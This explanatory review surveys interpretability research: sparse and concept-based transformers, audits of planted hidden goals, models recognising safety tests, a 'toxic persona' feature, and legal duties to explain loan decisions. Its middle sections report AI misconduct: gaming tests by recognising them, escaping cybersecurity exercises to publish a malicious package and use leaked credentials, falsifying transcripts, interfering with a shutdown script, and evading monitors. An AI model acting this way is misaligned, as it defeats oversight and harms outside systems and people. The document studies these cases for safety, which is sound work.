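A network with fewer connections leaves an agent or a person less to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept the entries of every weight matrix that were largest in magnitude and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2) gives (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). They gradually raised the share of zeros until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron has few connections as a result, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

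The models learned to write Python code. To measure circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it well when all other nodes were fixed at their average values (mean ablation). A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well.

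One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

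Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, since it predicted a mistake on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

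The main drawback of sparse models is that, by Gao and colleagues' estimate, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Adding zeros to a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but at most 90% of their weights are zero.

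Language models can help to interpret these networks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain single weights. They removed a weight, collected the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might identify such places in a text. To test a program, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered:

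$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the predicted places brings the loss down to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed.

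| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

In Pythia, nearly all descriptions that initially seemed to work failed the strictest test. Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes their scores noisy, but the sparse models still did better when comparing weights with effects of similar size. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of nonzero weights had no reliable description.

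### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Another approach is to keep the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations affect the output at each token. TopK autoencoders use the same rule, but here it is built into the model itself.

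A language model's descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity on new examples with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss, although that model needed only an eighth as many neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of the probability of "eat". On 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median circuit had 12.

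The model is mainly useful for testing other methods, because researchers know which neurons produced each output. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of its MLP blocks and compared their features with the vectors that the neurons write. On average, a neuron's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder feature and 0.47 with the closest autoencoder feature. This supports using transcoders to trace computations, at least in a very small model.

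They also trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron combined words for body parts with expressions of time, among other things. Compression can therefore produce the arbitrary mixtures that Cammarata believes are rare in ordinary language models. But this dense block was trained to imitate one eight times its size, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

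### Models with built-in concepts

The company Guide Labs builds named concepts into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The team first had software label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. They then placed a concept module between the transformer's last layer and its output, and trained the two together. The module splits the final vector into three parts, so that the logit of a token $y$ is

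$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot k + W_y \cdot u + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the stored vector for the token, $k$ comes from the labelled concepts, $u$ comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. If the three terms are 6, 3 and 1, the labelled concepts contribute 60% of the logit.

In August 2026 the company reported, in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), that four measures improve as such models receive more training compute:

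- how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts;
- how distinct the labelled and discovered concepts are from each other;
- how much of each prediction goes through concepts instead of the remainder;
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its label.

The team fitted each measure $m$ to the number of parameters $P$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$m \approx e \pm \left(\frac{a}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\right)$$

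where $e$ is the value that the measure approaches and the other constants come from the fit. The formula explained 62–94% of the variation between models. Detection and distinctness depended more on the number of parameters, and the match with labels depended more on data. On three measures, Steerling-8B landed close to the forecast from much smaller models, and on the fourth it did better.

These results and the following performance comparisons all come from the model's developer. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the model beats Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023.

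The scaling results also don't establish the broader claim that larger models become easier to understand. Training directly rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and keeping them distinct from the others, so it isn't surprising that larger models do this better. The split is exact only for the last step of the computation. It could show that a concept for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin", but not how the transformer got from "Dallas" to Texas. None of the four measures applies to a model without a concept module.

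### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

To explain a model already in use, researchers need to link it to the sparse network. Gao and colleagues tried to do this with bridges, pairs of maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. They trained a sparse model and its bridges together so that a run could start in one model, continue in the other and still produce similar predictions.

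They then gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the "quote type" activation to its value for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model has corresponding directions that influence its answers, but not that it uses the same circuit.

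*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix $W$ from an existing model by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it like a feature. When the researchers replaced a single matrix, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits that preserved the model's predictions equally well. Fitting $A$ and $B$ took less than 1% as much data as training the transcoder.

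Researchers replaced one matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small. There, they had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors added up. A unit with few connections can also still be hard to interpret, because the numbers it connects in an ordinary model may have no clear meaning.

Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on texts that involve one important behaviour, such as refusal or deception. The explanations it provides might not hold for other texts. This is a particular problem for deception, because researchers may not know in advance which situations bring it out.

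## What have these methods explained about deployed models?

In March 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in finding misbehaviour without knowing what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Since then, companies have used evidence from inside models to check them before release and to investigate models that broke into real computer systems.

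### The hidden goal

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a few specific behaviors.

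Three of the four teams found the goal. Between them they used SAE features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, and didn't find the goal. The researchers could check the answers against the training they had designed, which is a stronger test than is possible in most audits. But the contest doesn't show how much the features contributed, because the teams that could examine the model's internals could also search the training documents that described the flaws.

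Later work separates the two somewhat better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, did better than agents without it and could succeed without the training data. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into lists of words. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score highly with biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

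In all these cases, someone had planted a flaw, so there was one to find. When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, either the model has no hidden goal or the tools have missed one.

### Recognising a test

Safety tests are of little use if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

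Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it didn't recognise the test. They took a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction for test recognition, and subtracted this direction while the model worked:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{ordinary}}$ are activations from the two prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases when the direction was subtracted. Its good behaviour in the tests had therefore depended at least partly on recognising them as tests.

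The experiment is a causal test, but its result has more than one possible explanation. Subtracting a direction can disturb a model in other ways, and Nanda and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to show that such side effects didn't cause a change in behaviour. One control is to subtract unrelated directions of the same length. If those also produced misbehaviour in 8% of cases, test recognition would not explain the result. The experiment also doesn't show how the model recognises a test. Nor does it show whether the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use is close to 8%, since the edit only partly solved the problem.

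The lens audits of July 2026 found similar signs without starting from a pair of prompts. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during alignment tests, and ablating the corresponding directions could produce malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompts.

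In these cases internal evidence clearly added something, because the model's written reasoning did not mention the test.

### Bad advice and a "toxic persona"

In June 2025 OpenAI published an explanation of why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a widely used model, to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

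The researchers compared SAE feature activations before and after such training. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made such answers less common.

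This is perhaps the best case for a dictionary, because comparing features first suggested the idea of a persona. In some models trained on a mixture of right and wrong advice, the feature was already more active when the behavioural test still found no misalignment. But reading a model's reasoning can sometimes give the same clue. When OpenAI trained reasoning models on bad advice, some wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". GPT-4o, however, wrote no such reasoning before answering.

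The explanation doesn't cover why training on wrong advice about cars strengthens a general persona instead of just teaching the model some false facts about cars. The steering experiments only show what the feature does once it is active. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour, and this repair didn't depend on the feature.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

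In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

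The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded that the model believed this. In September, after a longer investigation, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs.

The investigators therefore compared the model's text with its activations. They used the template lens, which scores activations for individual words. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored higher than usual at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences. They also applied natural language autoencoders to the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't.

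Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Another reason for caution is that verbalisers can guess from the text. The autoencoder's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of the incident's tool calls one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. Running the autoencoder on an equally realistic simulated exercise would show how often it wrongly indicates that the environment is real.

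The investigators learned more by editing the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then running the model again from there. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route for uploading the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

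In another experiment, the model received a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The table shows how often the model stopped, by the number of its own turns between the reminder and the action.

| Turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. These tests changed the transcript, not the activations, so they can't show whether any hidden doubts influenced what the model did.

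For a second model, used only for internal research, the activations mostly gave no sign of hidden doubts. But the autoencoder consistently described the model as rationalising at one point in the incident, after it had established that its internet access was real. The investigators also asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with the task, and the autoencoder gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of them. The autoencoder gave no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This control makes the finding more credible, but when a model writes an argument for continuing, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

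Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training data and found no single cause. Milder forms occurred during training but did not become more common over time. The internal evidence helped address what the model believed, but did not explain why it had learned to reason this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

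Such investigations do not always use activations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability", and its investigators could not run the main model involved.

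### When simpler tools are enough

Reading what a model writes has also explained some cases. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described one to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. A reasoning model solving maths problems interfered with a script that would have shut it down, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. A colleague of Nanda's read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned task, or had reasoned that getting around the shutdown might be the real task. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, it stopped resisting. Changing the prompt tested the explanation causally, so the team didn't need to examine the activations.

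Written reasoning can be misleading, however. Nanda mentioned a study in which models sometimes answered yes to two contradictory questions, such as whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium and whether aluminium has a larger one than magnesium. Each time, the model wrote a plausible argument without mentioning that the order of the names had influenced its answer. He argues that, for safety, the reasoning can be incomplete as long as a model could not carry out a difficult harmful plan without revealing it there.

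The cybersecurity incidents show that a model's reasoning can either help or hinder a monitor. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors transcripts for dangerous actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would have caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

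Anthropic's probe classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents it studied in depth, including many before the models reached the public internet. But the exercises required the models to hack, so this mainly shows that the probes can detect hacking. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in such exercises because they flag too much. A probe that detects when a model crosses the boundary of an exercise would need examples of models doing that, and Anthropic hadn't been looking for this kind of failure before the incidents.

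For a known concept, training a dictionary has rarely been worth the extra effort. The direction that worked best against test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues say that SAEs did not beat it, which is consistent with the earlier comparisons between SAEs and ordinary probes. Internal features and descriptions have been most useful when nobody knew which concept to look for, or when a model left something important out of its reasoning.

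### Why two leading teams changed their aims

By December 2025, these experiences had led Google DeepMind's team to stop treating the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. In its new approach, which Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, researchers start with a specific safety problem and measure progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem they can test now. For example, to prevent future models from behaving differently when tested, they can try to suppress a current model's ability to recognize tests. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning.

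The change was partly a response to disappointing results. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Researchers could improve that score without learning what they could do with a more accurate reconstruction. Nanda and colleagues say the obstacles to near-complete understanding include SAEs' persistent reconstruction error, the way other parts of a network compensate for an ablation, the growing use of tools and long conversations, and the cost of networks designed to be interpretable.

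They also had positive reasons. Newer models show behaviour worth investigating, such as deception and recognising when they are being tested, and researchers can train models with known flaws to practise on. Partial understanding had been useful in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Nanda told Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change by Anthropic's team. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

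Lindsey emphasizes the growing need for such work more than past disappointments. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the demand for investigations such as those into the cybersecurity incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If written reasoning does become less informative, simple tools that read text will lose some of their advantage, and methods that read activations may prove more useful than the 2025 results suggest.

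### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on both the GPT-4 autoencoders and the sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in December 2025. He argues that it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is scheming, and that understanding the model's mechanisms would make this much easier. He compares this to using a proper debugger instead of printing messages from a program and guessing what went wrong. He also thinks research on small, faithful circuits has made more progress than the pessimists admit.

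The Mythos 5 investigation illustrates Gao's first argument. A model that believed the internet was simulated and a model that only wrote so might have acted alike for long stretches. Anthropic's tools found weak signs of a difference, and a complete account of the computation could in principle have settled which kind of model Mythos 5 was. But the sparse transformers, which have the clearest circuits so far, are tiny compared with Mythos 5, so his argument shows why full understanding would be valuable, not that researchers can achieve it in time.

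Other critics of the pragmatic approach fear that it will steer researchers away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. If a project has to beat a simple baseline on a practical task, researchers may choose whatever improves the score, even if it teaches them little about the model. Nanda and colleagues allow for research driven by curiosity, but they recommend limiting it, typically to two weeks, and then putting what was learned to a practical test. They recognise that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only responds to explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They also say they can't rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed, and they regard it as one bet among several.

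*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, agreeing with the pragmatic side that research needs to be grounded in actual behaviour and data but arguing that both sides are missing something. Barez and colleagues treat the two sides as separate orientations among at least six in the field, including the study of how models learn and the use of automated tools.

### The sceptics and the 2027 target

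Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted the value of mechanistic interpretability for years. In a May 2025 essay, he and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that we shouldn't expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. They also pointed out that years of research and investment had produced few useful results. They prefer to start with patterns across many activations that correspond to high-level concepts and use these to monitor and control the model, which is roughly what the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did.

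*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the complaint about usefulness with examples from AI engineering. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their method for visualising what a network responds to to build a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, later led to improvements in other kinds of language model. These examples show that studying a network's internals can improve its design, but they don't answer the argument about complexity, since neither required anything close to a full account of a large model.

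In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a target that doesn't require a full account either. The priorities Lindsey describes fit this target well, since it includes detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. But on the published evidence Anthropic hasn't reached it. Its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the PyPI incident, and the internal evidence it found afterwards was weak even though the investigators knew exactly which transcript to examine. To claim success, the company would also have to estimate how many problems its methods miss. Exercises with implanted goals can help estimate this for the kinds of flaw that researchers have thought to implant.

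## Do these explanations give people what they need?

Few people who ask for an explanation of a decision want to know how the network works. Someone whose loan application was rejected wants to know what to do next, or whether the bank made a mistake. A circuit can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help this person, while a single sentence about income may be enough.

### What people ask for

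In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the second half unspoken. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "people like you often default on loans" is a poor answer unless it comes with a reason. The person explaining fits the explanation to what they think the listener already knows, usually in conversation.

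Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. If someone asks why it labelled an animal a spider rather than a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The eyes and wings differ too, but the legs are enough. If the same person then asks why the label wasn't "octopus", the number of legs no longer helps, and the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. The computation was the same both times, so a trace of it would not show which answer to give.

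A contrast can also make explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that one only has to understand the difference between two cases, not every cause of the event. Circuit research already uses contrasts, since the logit difference compares two answers and patching compares two prompts. Whatever is the same in both cases drops out, even if nobody understands it. But a person still has to pick out one or two causes afterwards and adapt them to the listener.

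### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a bank uses a tiny network that reads three facts about an applicant: yearly income $I$ and existing debt $D$, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job $J$. It computes two features and a score:

$$\text{burden} = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - 0.3\,I), \qquad \text{newness} = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - J)$$

$$\text{score} = 4 - \text{burden} - \text{newness}$$

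The bank grants the loan if the score is at least 0. An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has been in the job for one year has a burden of 12 − 9 = 3 and a newness of 2. The score is −1, so the bank refuses the loan.

In the feature circuit, the applicant's income and debt activate a feature for high debt relative to income, with a strength of 3. The short time in the job activates a second feature, with a strength of 2. Together, the two features outweigh the 4 points every applicant starts with.

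Multiplying each input by its gradient, as in the attribution formula at the start, gives a list of input weights: +9 for income, −12 for debt and +1 for time in the job.

**A counterfactual.** With an income of €33,400, the bank would have granted the loan.

The weights identify debt as the largest influence against the applicant, but they don't show how much would have to change. They can also mislead about large changes. Another €20,000 a year in income would add only 3 points, not the 6 that the gradient suggests, because the burden feature reaches zero at an income of €40,000 and can't fall further. The circuit includes this threshold, so someone who can read it could work out the right answer. That is easy with two features, but a real circuit may have hundreds.

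To turn a circuit into a counterfactual explanation, someone has to choose the contrast (approving a loan rather than refusing it), decide which facts may change, search for a small change that reverses the decision, and rerun the whole model to check it. The rerun is necessary because a circuit describes the original run. An attribution graph of a language model, for example, typically holds the attention patterns fixed, but changing the applicant's income might change those patterns.

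None of these steps strictly requires knowing the circuit. Anyone who can run the model on altered applications can find a counterfactual, so there is strong reason to doubt that a refused applicant needs a mechanistic explanation.

Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, though, so someone has to choose which one to mention. In the example, a debt of €11,000 or one more year in the job would also have been enough. Suppose the 2 points in the second feature came from the applicant's address instead of the job. The sentence about income would still be true, and so would a sentence saying that the bank would have granted the loan to the same person in another district. The applicant would need to know this to complain of discrimination, but the bank could send only the sentence about income without stating anything false.

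Some counterfactuals are true but meaningless. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that searching for them in deep networks produces adversarial examples, small changes that reverse an output for no reason a person would recognise. If a language model read the application as text, the smallest change that reversed the refusal might be writing the date differently. A circuit could help by showing whether a proposed change reverses the decision through the features for income and debt.

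### Who is asking

The applicant and others might want this refusal explained. The table gives a typical question for each of them and the evidence that would probably help most.

| Who asks | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have to change, and did the bank use wrong or unlawful information? | A counterfactual and the data that counted |
| Loan officer | Should I overrule the model? | The main reasons, and how often the model errs in similar cases |
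| Engineer | Why does the model refuse people who would repay? | Features that recur among the errors |
| Auditor | Does the model use address as a substitute for ethnic origin? | Tests on many applications, then internal evidence if those leave doubt |
| Scientist | Has the model learned something new about debt? | A feature whose meaning holds up on new data |

The loan officer has the hardest job in some ways, with a few minutes per case and personal responsibility for the result. An explanation is useful to the officer only if it helps separate the model's good decisions from its bad ones. One that makes every refusal look sensible would make the officer worse at the job.

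Engineers, auditors and scientists have more time and can learn to use specialised tools. They also tend to ask about many cases, so a circuit for one applicant gives them only part of what they need. An auditor who finds the address feature in a single refusal still has to find out how often it affects decisions.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine takes alone if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

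The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It even sent a score that suggested her credit was very good.

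An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that a woman scored by a company should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

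The Court of Justice took a different view of what makes an explanation intelligible. It held that she had a right to a concise and accessible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

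By this standard, a bank that sent an applicant an attribution graph would probably not meet its duty, while a well-chosen counterfactual could be enough. But even a readable letter falls short if it doesn't describe what was "actually applied". The company in Vienna had given the woman information that conflicted with the assessment used against her, and the court required it to explain how it had reached the real result.

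The EU's AI Act adds a second right in *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes online through its AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems, significantly affects a person, and harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

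A refused borrower probably can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments adopted that summer did not postpone Article 86 itself. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the amended text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) delays the classification rules until 2 December 2027 for a group of uses that, according to the law firm Cobalt, includes creditworthiness assessment. Systems already on the market by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

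The GDPR articles, the ruling and Article 86 all leave open how an organisation finds out why its system reached a decision, so none of them requires mechanistic evidence. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that an explanation should let people detect errors and discrimination and decide whether to complain. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observed that people cannot use their right to correct data unless they can see the errors, or their right not to suffer discrimination unless they can see which factors counted. A counterfactual about income meets neither need. BEUC wants official guidelines to state this link between explanations and other rights, and wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked.

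### Do features help people predict a network?

Researchers can measure whether people understand an explanation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did so for feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate one part of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers had widely used such images to argue that the inside of the image classifier InceptionV1 is understandable.

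Participants saw reference images for one feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the feature map strongly. In the first experiment, ten people did this with synthetic reference images, with ordinary photographs that activated the feature map strongly, and with no reference images.

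| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50%, the rate for guessing |
| Synthetic | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, but the photographs, included as a simple baseline, helped more. With photographs, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident when they were right. In a second experiment, with 23 people, laypeople and participants familiar with such networks did not differ significantly. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

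These figures are close to a best case because the researchers chose the new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations, so people never had to judge a borderline image. The task also tested only whether people understood the feature map. A participant with a perfect score would know what activates one part of the network, but not whether that part affected the label. The later, larger study of nine image models used a similar task and found newer models no easier to interpret.

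Experiments with extracted features are at an earlier stage. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool for the kind of question engineers ask. Two of the three work at Capital One, an American bank, but the model they studied sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on one of the model's layers, allowing eight features to be active on each token.

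For each feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts how often the model labels them correctly. An engineer who wants to know why the model mistakes technology articles for business news can rank the features by how often that mistake occurs when they are active. The ranking only finds features that accompany the mistake, because the tool doesn't ablate them to see whether they cause it.

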